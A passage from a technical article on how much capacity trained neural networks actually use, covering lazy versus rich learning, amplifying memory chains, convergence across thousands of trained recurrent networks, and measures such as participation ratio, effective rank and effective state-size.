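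In the lazy regime, with large starting weights, the hidden units already respond to many random combinations of the inputs. Training barely changes them and mainly adjusts the output weights until they combine these responses in a useful way. In the rich regime, with small starting weights, training changes all the weights substantially, and the hidden units' weights come to align with the four possible input patterns. Rich learning takes longer, and the error often stalls before it falls.

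Both networks solve the problem, but their hidden layers contain different things. The difference is easier to see in a task where part of the input is irrelevant. Flesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. Only leaf density mattered in one garden, and only branch density in the other. Researchers trained networks on a simplified version. The lazy networks kept both features in both gardens, while the rich networks compressed whichever feature was irrelevant in that garden. Someone who knew only the task could predict that the hidden layer would represent the relevant feature, but not whether it would also represent the irrelevant one.

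Evidence from brains is mixed. Brain scans of people doing the tree task resembled the rich networks. In another study, using a dual memory task, neural activity had nearly the highest dimensionality possible, as lazy learning would predict. Flesch and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional activity makes it easy to learn a new rule from the same activity, while low-dimensional activity is more robust and generalises better.

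The task also affects the regime. Flesch and colleagues cite a comparison of recurrent networks in which representations became structured on tasks with context-dependent rules but stayed random on tasks without such rules. The starting weights and the task are therefore not wholly separate explanations, a problem that also affects the largest test of this view.

### One number and one delay

The strongest case for many structures comes from a task with almost nothing in it, the delayed recall of one number that Qian and Pehlevan studied in their 2026 paper. The number arrives as the size of a brief pulse, and the output matters only once, after a delay $\tau$. If $x$ is the activity, $W$ the recurrent weights, $b$ the input weights and $c$ the output weights, the network follows

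$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y = c^{T}x,$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. Without recurrent weights, activity fades within about one unit of time. The task demand is a single number, so one dimension is enough however long the delay.

Many different weight matrices meet this demand exactly. To choose among them, Qian and Pehlevan looked for the network with the lowest total cost,

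$$\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^2\,dt + \lambda\left(\|W\|^2 + \|b\|^2\right).$$

The integral adds up the squared activity over all time, averaged over the possible inputs, and the bracket adds up the squared weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the weights count relative to activity. The overall size of $c$ is fixed at one, because otherwise a network could make its activity arbitrarily small and compensate with a large readout.

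When the penalty on large weights is strong, the best network is the rank-one solution, in which the input, the recurrent weights and the output all share one direction. For delays of one time unit or more, the recurrent weights almost exactly cancel the decay, so the stored number barely changes. The squared weights then add up to about two, and Qian and Pehlevan proved that no stable network can solve the task with a smaller sum. Gradient descent from small starting weights comes close to this network, but for delays longer than two units it makes the stored signal grow over time unless something caps the recurrent weights.

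The rank-one network uses a lot of activity because it keeps holding the number long after the output was due. Letting the memory fade reduces this activity, but then the input has to be larger to make up for the loss. For a single unit, the best compromise has a total activity of $e\tau$, or about $2.7\tau$.

A chain can work with much less total activity. Each stage drives the next more strongly than the previous stage drove it, so a faint signal grows as it moves along and peaks at the output around time $\tau$. With $N$ stages and strong enough amplification, the total activity falls to about $\pi\tau/N$, and no linear network of $N$ units can go below $\tau/N$. For a delay of ten time units, the total activity is about 27 for the single unit and 0.6 for a chain of 50.

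Strong links require large weights, so the price of weights determines how long the chain should be. In a chain of $m$ stages, the signal has to pass through all of them in time $\tau$, so each link needs a strength of about $m/\tau$. The squares of $m$ such links add up to $m^3/\tau^2$. Leaving out constant factors, the total cost is

$$\frac{\tau}{m} + \lambda\,\frac{m^3}{\tau^2},$$

which is lowest when

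$$m \sim \lambda^{-1/4}\,\tau^{3/4}.$$

The network has to store only one number, however long the best chain is. Dividing the penalty on weights by 10,000 makes the best chain ten times as long, and multiplying the delay by 16 makes it eight times as long.

Qian and Pehlevan don't expect these exponents to hold in general, since they come from a simplified chain in which all the links are the same. But when they optimised networks of 50 units without assuming a chain, the effective rank (the number of singular values above 0.01) again rose as the penalty on weights decreased. The optimised networks resembled amplifying chains with some feedback connections.

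At any one moment, the number lies along a single direction of the state, as the task demand would suggest. In a chain, that direction changes from stage to stage, so the recurrent matrix needs another independent direction for each one. If the signal enters at the far end, cutting any link stops it from reaching the output, so every stage is part of the network's used capacity. Two networks with the same task demand can therefore differ greatly in the capacity they use, even though neither wastes any when judged by its own objective.

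The chain depends on the delay being fixed. If the delay varied unpredictably, the output would have to be right at many different times, and a chain that peaks at one of them would fail. The description "remember one number" leaves out whether the delay is fixed, even though this greatly affects which structures can do the task.

Qian and Pehlevan partly addressed this with nonlinear networks of 80 units, which had to remember either +1 or −1 and hold the right output throughout a short window. When the penalty on weights was large, the networks stored the two values in two stable states. Below a certain penalty, these solutions disappeared. The networks then carried the memory through a sequence of temporary patterns, and the effective rank again grew roughly as a power of the penalty.

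### Activity that hides the rank

Recordings of activity in these linear networks would have shown little of this. As the penalty on weights decreased, the rank rose, but the effective dimensionality of the activity (measured by the participation ratio, which counts how many directions share the variance) barely changed. This is because the signal grows at every stage of the chain, so activity is much larger near the output than earlier on. Earlier stages therefore account for very little of the variance, even though a small disturbance there can have a large effect on the output.

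That sensitivity is a weakness when there is noise. For the network to recall the number at full size, the activity at each moment of the delay, multiplied by the sensitivity of the final output to it, has to come to exactly one. If the activity shrinks, the sensitivity has to grow. Let $E_x$ be the total squared activity for an input of one, and $E_q$ the total squared sensitivity. Then

$$E_x E_q \geq \tau^2.$$

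When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty for sensitivity to noise, the networks could no longer stay almost inactive during the delay. The earlier stages were visibly active, and the dimensionality of their activity rose with the rank. The same measurement can therefore detect the extra structure in one network but not in another.

They also compared networks with recordings from part of the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue for "left" or "right". They trained networks of 128 units to reproduce one signal from the recordings until just after the animal's cue to respond, then tested whether the networks predicted the rest. The signal failed to fade in networks trained with a very heavy penalty on weights, and it faded too fast in those with a very heavy penalty on activity. Networks between these extremes did better, which suggests that the solution with the smallest weights is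 a poor default guess about a brain.

These results are stronger evidence of what a task permits than of what training produces. Qian and Pehlevan minimised the cost function directly with a specialised optimiser for the linear networks, and trained the nonlinear ones with explicit penalties. They leave open how a brain would learn such a chain.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for alternatives without specifying what they should look like. Their method, Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation, starts with an ordinary trained network as a reference. A second network then learns the same task with an added penalty, which is larger the better a weighted sum of its activity predicts the reference's activity. A third network learns the task with a penalty for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

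The penalty ignores the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must have that in common. It measures how well the new network predicts the reference, which exposes any complete copy of the usual solution. If it measured how well the reference predicted the new network, a mass of irrelevant activity could mask such a copy.

On the 3-bit flip-flop task, ordinary networks learned the familiar cube of stable states. The first alternative network had no stable state for any of the eight outputs, and its activity circled around unstable points. The second had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, but none was stable. Both alternatives still had to keep the eight output combinations apart, as the counting bound requires, but they did so through continuous movement rather than stable states.

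The same thing happened in a task that required remembering an angle. Ordinary networks kept the angle on a ring of resting states, so the direction that encoded it stayed the same throughout the delay, whereas in the first alternative that direction rotated. In the task with two signals and a cue, a weighted sum of the activity was enough to recover the cue from ordinary networks, but recovering it from the alternatives with similar accuracy required a nonlinear method. A researcher might therefore reason correctly that the cue must be in the network but miss it by using a linear method.

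One can object that the alternatives didn't solve the tasks equally well. Their outputs on the flip-flop task had slight but noticeable imperfections, and ordinary networks usually performed better under the conditions they had trained on. Some alternatives did better under other conditions, such as high noise on the flip-flop and two-signal tasks. So the comparison shows that quite different structures can come close to the usual accuracy, but it doesn't show that every structure can reach exactly the same error.

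### The Contravariance Principle

Cao and Yamins (2024) offer a general reply in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2*. They base the Contravariance Principle on the idea that the stricter a task's constraints are, the fewer models can satisfy them all at once. If that is right, the variety of structures found in small laboratory tasks may be weak evidence about networks that perform difficult ones.

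The argument is simplest when the harder task contains the easier one. Suppose a network has to report which of two pulses was larger, and in a harder version it must also report the size of the difference. Any network that solves the harder version also solves the easier one if we ignore its extra output, though the reverse isn't true. So among networks of a given size, the harder version can't have more solutions than the easier one.

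But having fewer solutions doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are similar. They may differ from one another as much as the original set did. The argument also doesn't show which of them training will find, so experiments are needed to determine whether harder tasks make trained networks more alike.

### A test on 3,400 networks

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks to find out, 50 for each of 68 experimental settings. They used four tasks:

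- the N-bit flip-flop
- Delayed Discrimination, in which the network reports which of two pulses was larger
- Sine Wave Generation, in which the network produces a wave at a given frequency
- Path Integration, in which the network tracks its position from its speed and direction

Training continued for a few rounds after the error fell below a threshold for the task, so that the networks in each comparison performed about equally well.

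They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or, in Delayed Discrimination, the delay) and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis. This method fits a linear rule that predicts the next step of each network's activity from recent steps, then measures how far apart two networks' rules are after the best possible rotation. For weights, they renumbered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weight matrices.

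They also made the tasks harder in three ways. They added input and output channels to all four tasks (for Path Integration, a third spatial dimension). In Delayed Discrimination, they also lengthened the delay and, separately, asked for the size of the difference as well as its sign. All three changes had the same effects, which the table lists alongside those of the other factors they varied.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
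|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high rank or for many non-zero weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the Contravariance Principle for dynamics and behaviour. Huang and colleagues also found the pattern for dynamics and weights when they trained networks to predict a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables, and in a preliminary test with another recurrent architecture. But the networks did not become identical. The usual distance between different networks was about ten times the distance they measured between two halves of one network's activity.

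Harder tasks, however, made the networks' weights differ more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the solutions to a harder task lie further apart in the space of possible weights, and that training also moves the weights further from their random starting values. Part of the effect may come from larger weights, since doubling every weight in two networks also doubles the distance between them. Whatever the cause, networks with similar dynamics can have very different weights, so the principle is little help in predicting them.

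The larger networks were more alike at every level, even though a larger network has room for more solutions. Training evidently does not reach all the solutions that exist. The greater similarity appeared in a training setup that kept the strength of feature learning constant. Under ordinary scaling, the widest flip-flop networks learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

### Harder tasks and feature learning

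Task difficulty and feature learning are hard to separate in this experiment. When Huang and colleagues made a task harder, the weights moved further during training and each weight's influence on the output changed more, both of which are signs of stronger feature learning. Random starting features that are good enough for one channel may not be for several, so the network has to learn new ones.

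To test feature learning by itself, they kept each task the same and changed a setting that controls how strongly training reshapes the network. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike, just as harder tasks had. Harder tasks may therefore reduce variety because they leave fewer solutions, as Cao and Yamins argue, or because they push networks out of the lazy regime, in which each network keeps many of its own random features. The main experiment let the number of solutions and the strength of feature learning change together.

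The results for behaviour suggest that feature learning isn't the whole explanation. Harder tasks made networks behave more alike on longer trials, while stronger feature learning made them behave less alike, perhaps because the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely. If harder tasks affected behaviour only by strengthening feature learning, both changes should have had the same effect. Training networks on easy and hard versions of a task with equally strong feature learning would show more clearly whether difficulty has a separate effect.

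Support for the principle also depends on which property of the networks is compared. Huang and colleagues measured representational similarity too, by finding the main directions of activity in two networks and checking how well they correlate. This measure didn't change consistently with task difficulty or any of the other factors. They argue that it is the wrong test for a recurrent network because it treats each state as an isolated point and leaves out how one state leads to the next. That is a fair reason to prefer the dynamical measure for studying how a network computes. But which variables a network holds, and in which directions, is a question about representations, and the experiment showed no general convergence in those.

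The dynamical measure may also have missed differences between the trained networks, because Huang and colleagues first discarded the directions of activity that made up the last 1 percent of the variance. In Qian and Pehlevan's activity-efficient networks, directions with very little variance had some of the largest effects on the output. The trained networks could have had such directions too.

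### Why agreement does not show that networks are minimal

Agreement between independently trained networks does not show that the task forced them into the only structure available. The theorem about smallest machines implies that any two machines of the minimum size must be alike, but machines can also be alike without being that small. For example, two flip-flop networks with the same 18 unnecessary fixed points would agree perfectly.

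The networks may also agree because they were trained the same way, as the 40 ordinary networks on the two-signal task were. Qian and Pehlevan cite a similar case, a study by Pagan and colleagues in which many networks trained on one decision task covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings. Training more networks the same way would mostly have produced more solutions in that part of the range.

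Researchers can also produce agreement between networks on purpose. In a summary of their work, Huang and colleagues recommend larger networks, regularisation (penalties on the weights) or harder tasks to anyone who wants models to converge on a common solution. A larger network has more available capacity, and the similarity scores don't show that it uses less of it. A strong penalty on activity could also lead every network to remember one number with a long chain, a structure with far more directions than the task demands.

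Differences in structure are better evidence about size. If two idealised machines give the same outputs for every possible input, but their structures differ by more than the names of their states, at least one of them has more states than it needs to produce those outputs.

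## The view that used capacity must be measured directly

On the third view, a task's demands give only a hypothesis about a network, which must be confirmed by measurement. For the 128-unit flip-flop network, a researcher would start with the hypothesis that it stores three bits in three dimensions, then examine the trained network to see whether it uses three dimensions or thirty. Parnichkun and colleagues give the main reason for this caution, which is that data, starting weights and training all affect how much memory a model uses.

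Artificial networks suit direct measurement well because researchers can record every unit on any input and rerun a network with parts removed. But they still have to choose what to measure. The most common measures count directions in the activity or the weights, without taking the outputs into account. These counts sometimes reflect used capacity well and sometimes very poorly.

### Counting directions

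Most of these measures start from a spectrum, a list of the strengths of the independent directions. For a network's activity, researchers record the unit values over many inputs and calculate the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. The spectrum is the set of this matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along the independent directions. For a weight matrix, or a state that is itself a matrix, the spectrum is the set of singular values.

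Suppose the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The activity varies along three directions, but one of them accounts for most of the variance. The participation ratio is a compromise between calling this one dimension and calling it three:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{64 + 1 + 1} \approx 1.5.$$

The ratio is $n$ if $n$ directions share the variance equally, and one if a single direction has all of it. Because the formula squares the eigenvalues, directions with little variance hardly affect it.

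Parnichkun and colleagues use an effective rank based on entropy. It first converts the values into shares of their total, here 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and then takes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) = e^{0.64} \approx 1.9.$$

This also comes to $n$ for $n$ equal values, but it gives weak directions more weight.

Thresholded rank is the number of values above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 the rank is 3, and with a cut-off of 2 it is 1. A common variant counts the directions needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Reaching 80 percent takes one direction, and reaching 95 percent takes all three.

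The same spectrum therefore has anywhere from one to three dimensions, and none of these answers is a mistake. Comparing studies is harder still because the measures respond differently to scale. Dividing every value by ten leaves the participation ratio and the effective rank unchanged but lowers the count above 0.5 from three to one. Results also depend on whether the formula uses singular values or their squares. If 8, 1 and 1 were the singular values of the recorded activity, its variances would be in the ratio 64:1:1, and the participation ratio would be about 1.06. *SPARE* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory of language models, defines the effective rank of a state using squared singular values, while Parnichkun and colleagues use unsquared ones for a measure with nearly the same name.

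Effective rank works well in simple cases where the right answer is known. *The Rank the Task Demands* (2026) reports on networks with matrix memories that were trained to track successive reorderings of three, four or five objects. These tasks need matrices of rank 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and each network had room for two more dimensions. When the target matrix was zero in the spare dimensions, the trained memories had effective ranks of 1.82, 2.82 and 3.77. These values are slightly low because effective rank equals the full rank only when all the directions are equally strong. When the target also filled the spare dimensions, the effective ranks rose to 3.77, 4.84 and 5.51. The reordering problem was the same in both cases, so a researcher who knew only that problem could have been wrong about the rank by two dimensions.

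The rank of a weight matrix is usually a worse guide to used capacity than the rank of a state. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) compares recurrent networks of 64, 128 and 256 units on the same two memory tasks. In the GRU and the LSTM, two standard architectures that use learned gates to control what the state keeps, the rank of the gate matrices at a 99 percent threshold grew in proportion to the number of units and nearly equalled it. Since the tasks were the same, this rank was tracking available capacity. One likely reason is that the full-rank random starting weights survived training, as they did in the networks of Schuessler and colleagues.

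A low rank at one moment can also be misleading because, as *SPARE* points out, the informative directions of a state may change over time. A state could have three strong directions at every step and still use thirty over a whole sequence.

### Straight directions and curved surfaces

All these formulas count straight-line directions, so they estimate the embedding dimension. A flat ring of activity, for example, has a participation ratio of two. To estimate the intrinsic dimension, researchers can count the recorded points within a small distance of a given point. If doubling the distance doubles the count, the points lie along a curve, and if it quadruples the count, they lie on a surface.

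Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, while the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. They describe recordings from the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in navigating mice. The activity had about three intrinsic dimensions, two of which corresponded to the animal's location, but its embedding dimension was much higher.

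Noise makes a curve appear to have extra dimensions, and Jazayeri and Ostojic note that most methods overestimate both kinds of dimension. Intrinsic dimension also does not capture discrete memory. The eight memory states of an ideal flip-flop network are separate points, so their intrinsic dimension is zero.

### Noise and small samples

Researchers calculate these measures from a limited number of noisy recordings, which can shift the result in either direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains both effects for the participation ratio. Noise that is equally strong in every direction adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. In a 128-unit network whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, adding 0.1 to every eigenvalue raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 7.5, because the other 125 eigenvalues rise from 0 to 0.1. The variance of this noise differed by a factor of 700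 among the networks in that study, so comparing their raw ratios could have been badly misleading.

Small samples have the opposite effect. Five recorded states can't span more than four directions around their average, however many the network uses. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are small. They derived a corrected version whose estimates stayed stable as the sample size changed, both for brain recordings and for the activations of a large language model. *Through the Looking Glass* uses a simpler remedy, which is to split the data into halves and calculate how activity in one half varies with activity in the other. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it tends to cancel.

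In brains, the number of recorded neurons matters as well. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, worked out the participation ratio for $N$ neurons with equal variance, in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$:

$$d = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho^2}.$$

If every pair of neurons has a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, dimensionality is about 9 for ten neurons, 50 for a hundred and 91 for a thousand, approaching a limit of $1/\rho^2$, or 100. In recordings from the taste area of rats' brains, dimensionality also rose in proportion to the number of neurons. Someone studying an artificial network can avoid this dependence on the number of neurons recorded by recording every unit, but still has to choose how many inputs to use and how long to run the network.

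### The random-network baseline

Even a correct measurement of low dimensionality may say little about the task. Neuroscientists have often taken low-dimensional activity as a sign that a circuit has a special organisation. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, asked whether a network with no organisation at all would look the same. The input $h_i$ to each neuron in their model follows

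$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(h_j) + f_i,$$

where $\phi$ converts a neuron's input into its firing rate. The connection strengths $J_{ij}$ and the constant outside inputs $f_i$ are random numbers. Nobody trained the network, and it performs no task. If the connections are strong enough, its activity fluctuates chaotically.

The length of the recording turns out to matter more than almost anything else. Activity in the cortex resembles itself for roughly 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement takes about a second. One reach therefore provides only about ten independent samples of the activity, which can't reveal many more than ten dimensions. If $D_\infty$ is the dimensionality over an unlimited time, $T$ the length of the recording and $\tau$ the time for which activity resembles itself, their result for recordings much longer than $\tau$ amounts to

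$$\frac{1}{D_T} = \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{\tau}{T}.$$

With $T/\tau = 10$, a network with 100 dimensions appears to have 9.1 and a network with 1,000 appears to have 9.9, so the two are barely distinguishable in the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues compared a random network of 800 neurons with recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching in eight directions. For times longer than $\tau$, the random network's dimensionality could be as low as the monkeys'. For shorter times the two differed, which they attribute to single-neuron details that the model omits. They also warn that their theory is least reliable for strong outside inputs, close to the point where the chaotic activity dies out.

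This agreement isn't evidence that motor cortex is random, because almost any network would have fitted at these recording lengths. The possible predictions covered a range of only about three dimensions and differed little from those for unconnected neurons. But if a network without a task has activity of equally low dimensionality, low dimensionality alone can't show that a task has shaped the circuit. Gao and Ganguli's limit led to a similar warning for simple tasks. In an artificial network, the matching control is easy to run by recording the same network before training, on the same inputs and for the same number of steps.

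Zhao and colleagues suggest longer recordings and additional measurements, such as comparing the directions of the fluctuations in two situations. In the random network, these directions change quickly as the outside input grows stronger, so if they stayed the same in a circuit, some further structure would be needed to explain why.

### Variance and importance

The participation ratio and the variance thresholds both rely on the assumption that directions with more variance matter more. This assumption failed in Qian and Pehlevan's amplifying chains, where some of the directions with the least variance had some of the largest effects. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that it also fails after ordinary training.

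In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each zero or one, and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network output both features perfectly on inputs it had never seen. Its last hidden layer fed both outputs in the same way, through weighted sums, so the two features had the same role from that point on. Yet the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5 percent. A plot of the layer's two strongest directions showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one.

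Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. The rest came from the many ways to compute a hard feature. A network can combine the four inputs through various intermediate steps, which spreads the variance over patterns that a regression on the final answer misses. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance in all patterns of those four inputs, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in transformers, which represented features more strongly when they had to output them earlier.

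This is a serious problem for counting dimensions. Suppose a network has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, with an easy feature along the first direction and a hard feature along the second. An 80 percent threshold would keep only the first direction, and the researcher would conclude that a network representing two features has one dimension. Such a low count can't refute a hypothesis based on the task, because if the outputs are right for both features, both are somewhere in the layer.

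### Decodable and used information

Researchers can look for a particular variable with a probe, a simple model (usually a weighted sum) trained to predict the variable from a network's activity. A probe can find features with very little variance, but its success only shows that the activity contains the variable, and the outputs may not depend on it. In the experiment with two features, a probe could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 percent accuracy before training, because random layers pass on much of their input whether or not anything uses it.

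Recurrent networks can hold a lot of unused information too. In *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) study a standard measure called memory capacity. It is the share of the variance in a past input that a weighted sum of the network's current state can recover, added up over all delays. In theory, a linear network of $N$ units with random weights has a memory capacity of exactly $N$ (with probability one), so a network of 128 such units has a capacity of 128 before it is given any task. This is available capacity, and a task may use much less of it. For example, a readout that needs only the last input would use one of those 128 dimensions.

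Many published estimates of memory capacity contradict this theory, and Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancy to numerical error. Inputs from the distant past often affect the state along nearly the same direction, so it is hard to determine numerically whether those directions are independent. The usual methods can then give totals that are too high or too low. Some researchers had recommended particular network designs because they seemed to increase memory capacity, when it was already at its maximum.

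A system can also use information that a probe doesn't find. Jazayeri and Ostojic observe that although an experimenter may apply a linear decoder to a brain area, there is no prior reason to assume the brain relies on one. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way would use its variables at every step, but its activity would look like noise to anyone without the key.

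To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see what happens to the outputs. In an ablation, they remove a unit or a direction from the activity, for example by fixing it at its average value. In a more specific intervention, they change the activity to what it would have been for a different input and check whether the output changes to match. Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if a decoder can reliably recover the information from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

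Suppose a probe shows that a flip-flop network's state contains the time since the last pulse, which no correct output depends on. A researcher could shift the state along the direction the probe found, as if the pulse had come ten steps earlier, and let the network continue running. If the outputs stay the same through later pulses and long stretches of zeros, the network stores the timing but doesn't use it. If an output flips, that direction also carries information that affects the outputs. The test has to run for many steps because part of the state may affect only later outputs.

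Ablations can also mislead. If a network keeps two copies of a bit, removing either copy alone may change nothing, and someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither is in use. Ablation can also make an unused unit look important, because setting the unit to an unusual value can disrupt the network by putting it in a state that never occurred in training.

When researchers can't intervene, as is often the case in brains, they can partly solve the problem by measuring only the activity in one area that predicts activity in another. According to *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on this method, the connection may formally have ten dimensions while two carry most of the predictive information. Applying the participation ratio to the predictable variance then gives a figure close to two. The method excludes activity that never seems to reach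 the second area, but it is still correlational and still gives little weight to weak directions.

### Effective state-size

Effective state-size (ESS) avoids part of this problem because it measures the effect of past inputs on outputs. Parnichkun and colleagues define it for one layer of a sequence model. First, they write the layer as a matrix $T$ that maps a list of inputs $u$ to a list of outputs $y = Tu$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of input $j$ in output $i$. Entries above the diagonal are zero because an output can't depend on later inputs.

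Take a layer that keeps a running total and forgets half of it at each step. Over four steps, its matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac18 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The next step is to pick a moment and divide the sequence into past and future. Just before step 3, the past consists of inputs 1 and 2, and the future consists of outputs 3 and 4. The block of $T$ that connects them is in the lower left corner:

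$$H_3 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac18 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Everything the past contributes to the future passes through this block. Its second row is half its first, so its rank is one, and the ESS at step 3 is one. That is the right answer, since the layer needs only the current total. For comparison, consider a layer that outputs whatever it received two steps earlier. Its block is

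$$H_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two. This layer has to hold both earlier inputs, because it will need each of them separately.

The theorem behind the measure states that if $T$ is fixed, the rank of $H_i$ is the smallest state with which any linear recurrence can reproduce the layer at step $i$. One half of the proof is short. A recurrence with $n$ state variables first compresses the past inputs into $n$ numbers and then computes the future outputs from them. The block is therefore a product of two matrices,

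$$H_i = F_i P_i,$$

where $P_i$ turns past inputs into the state and $F_i$ turns the state into future outputs. Since everything passes through $n$ numbers, the rank of the product can't exceed $n$. For the other half, Parnichkun and colleagues split each block into two factors with exactly as many numbers between them as its rank, and show how to construct a working recurrence from these factors. This is the linear counterpart of the argument about histories. If two pasts give the same result when multiplied by $H_i$, the layer has no need to keep them apart.

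Using the block rather than the whole matrix is important because a layer with no memory can still have a full-rank matrix. For example, a layer that copies each input straight to the output has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its matrix has full rank, but all its blocks from past to future are zero.

Some layers need a state that keeps growing. *Riordan Arrays as Structured Operators for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a fixed state of $d$ numbers is possible only if no block that maps past inputs to future outputs has a rank above $d$. A layer whose weights come from Pascal's triangle doesn't meet this condition, because the effect of the input at position $k$ follows a polynomial of degree $k$. Polynomials of different degrees are linearly independent, so each new input adds a dimension to the state.

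In trained layers, the singular values of the blocks are rarely exactly zero, so ESS again depends on the choice of formula. One version counts the singular values above a tolerance. For a fixed matrix, this count is the size of the smallest state that reproduces the layer to within that tolerance. The other version, the entropy-based effective rank, needs no tolerance. It ignores the overall scale of the singular values, which helps when comparing different layers but can mislead when comparing different moments in one sequence.

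### When the matrix depends on the input

In a transformer, attention calculates the weights in $T$ from the input, so each text has its own matrix. The layer still needs at least as many state variables as the rank of the matrix's blocks, but it may need more, because the smallest recurrence in the proof could depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet, and a real network can't use those.

For example, a text might list a hundred names with telephone numbers and end with a question about one of them. In an idealised layer, every later output would draw only on the entry for that name, so the block from past to future would have rank one, and the ESS for this text would be one. But before the question arrived, any entry might have been needed, so the layer would have had to store all hundred, which takes far more memory than an ESS of one suggests. This is why Parnichkun and colleagues call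 ESS a proxy for the memory in use when the matrix depends on the input.

They contrast ESS with the theoretically realisable state size (TSS), a form of available capacity equal to the largest state that the layer's structure provides. Linear attention is a variant of attention with a state of fixed size. Its TSS for each channel (one of the numbers the layer processes in parallel) is the number of channels divided by the number of heads, which are groups of channels with a shared attention pattern. A layer with 512 channels and eight heads has a TSS of 64 per channel, regardless of its training. In ordinary attention, the TSS per channel grows by one with every token. Dividing ESS by TSS gives the fraction of the state in use. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) defines a similar fraction for the state itself, its effective rank divided by its highest possible rank.

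One test of ESS is whether it predicts how far a layer can shrink. Parnichkun and colleagues trained smaller layers to imitate already trained layers with a TSS of 256. At every size they tried, layers with a higher ESS were harder to imitate. ESS also correlated more closely with performance on recall tasks than TSS did, and it changes as language models read text.

But a high ESS doesn't mean that a layer is doing anything useful. Parnichkun and colleagues also fed random noise to untrained layers, and in one common type the ESS rose steadily with the size of the state. ESS measures how much of the past affects a layer's outputs, whether or not the task requires it. It also doesn't show that later layers use those outputs. And it can't be applied to networks like the 128-unit one in the flip-flop example, where the state passes through a nonlinear function at each step, so the outputs aren't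 weighted sums of the inputs.

### Measuring the use of parameters

None of the measures so far applies to the knowledge that a network stores in its parameters. Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed one that does, at least indirectly. Instead of adjusting all $D$ parameters freely, they trained a network with only $d$ adjustable numbers $z$:

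$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\theta_0$ holds their random starting values, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads each adjustable number over all the parameters. They raised $d$ until the network reached 90 percent of its usual performance, and called that value of $d$ the intrinsic dimension of the training problem. For a network with about 199,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750.

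This quantity measures how many independent adjustments are enough to learn a task from a random start. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of activity. The finished network still has 199,000 parameters, and it may rely on their random initial values, as the networks of Schuessler and colleagues did. Ordinary training isn't limited to 750 directions, so the result doesn't show what a normally trained network uses.

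Pruning comes closer to answering that question. Researchers remove connections or units, often those with the smallest weights, and look for the smallest remaining network that performs as well as the original. If they don't retrain it, the result shows that the original network could do the task without the removed parts. If they retrain after each cut, as Tamura and Tanaka did with their flip-flop networks, the remaining parts can take on new functions, so the final size shows how small a network retraining can produce from the original.

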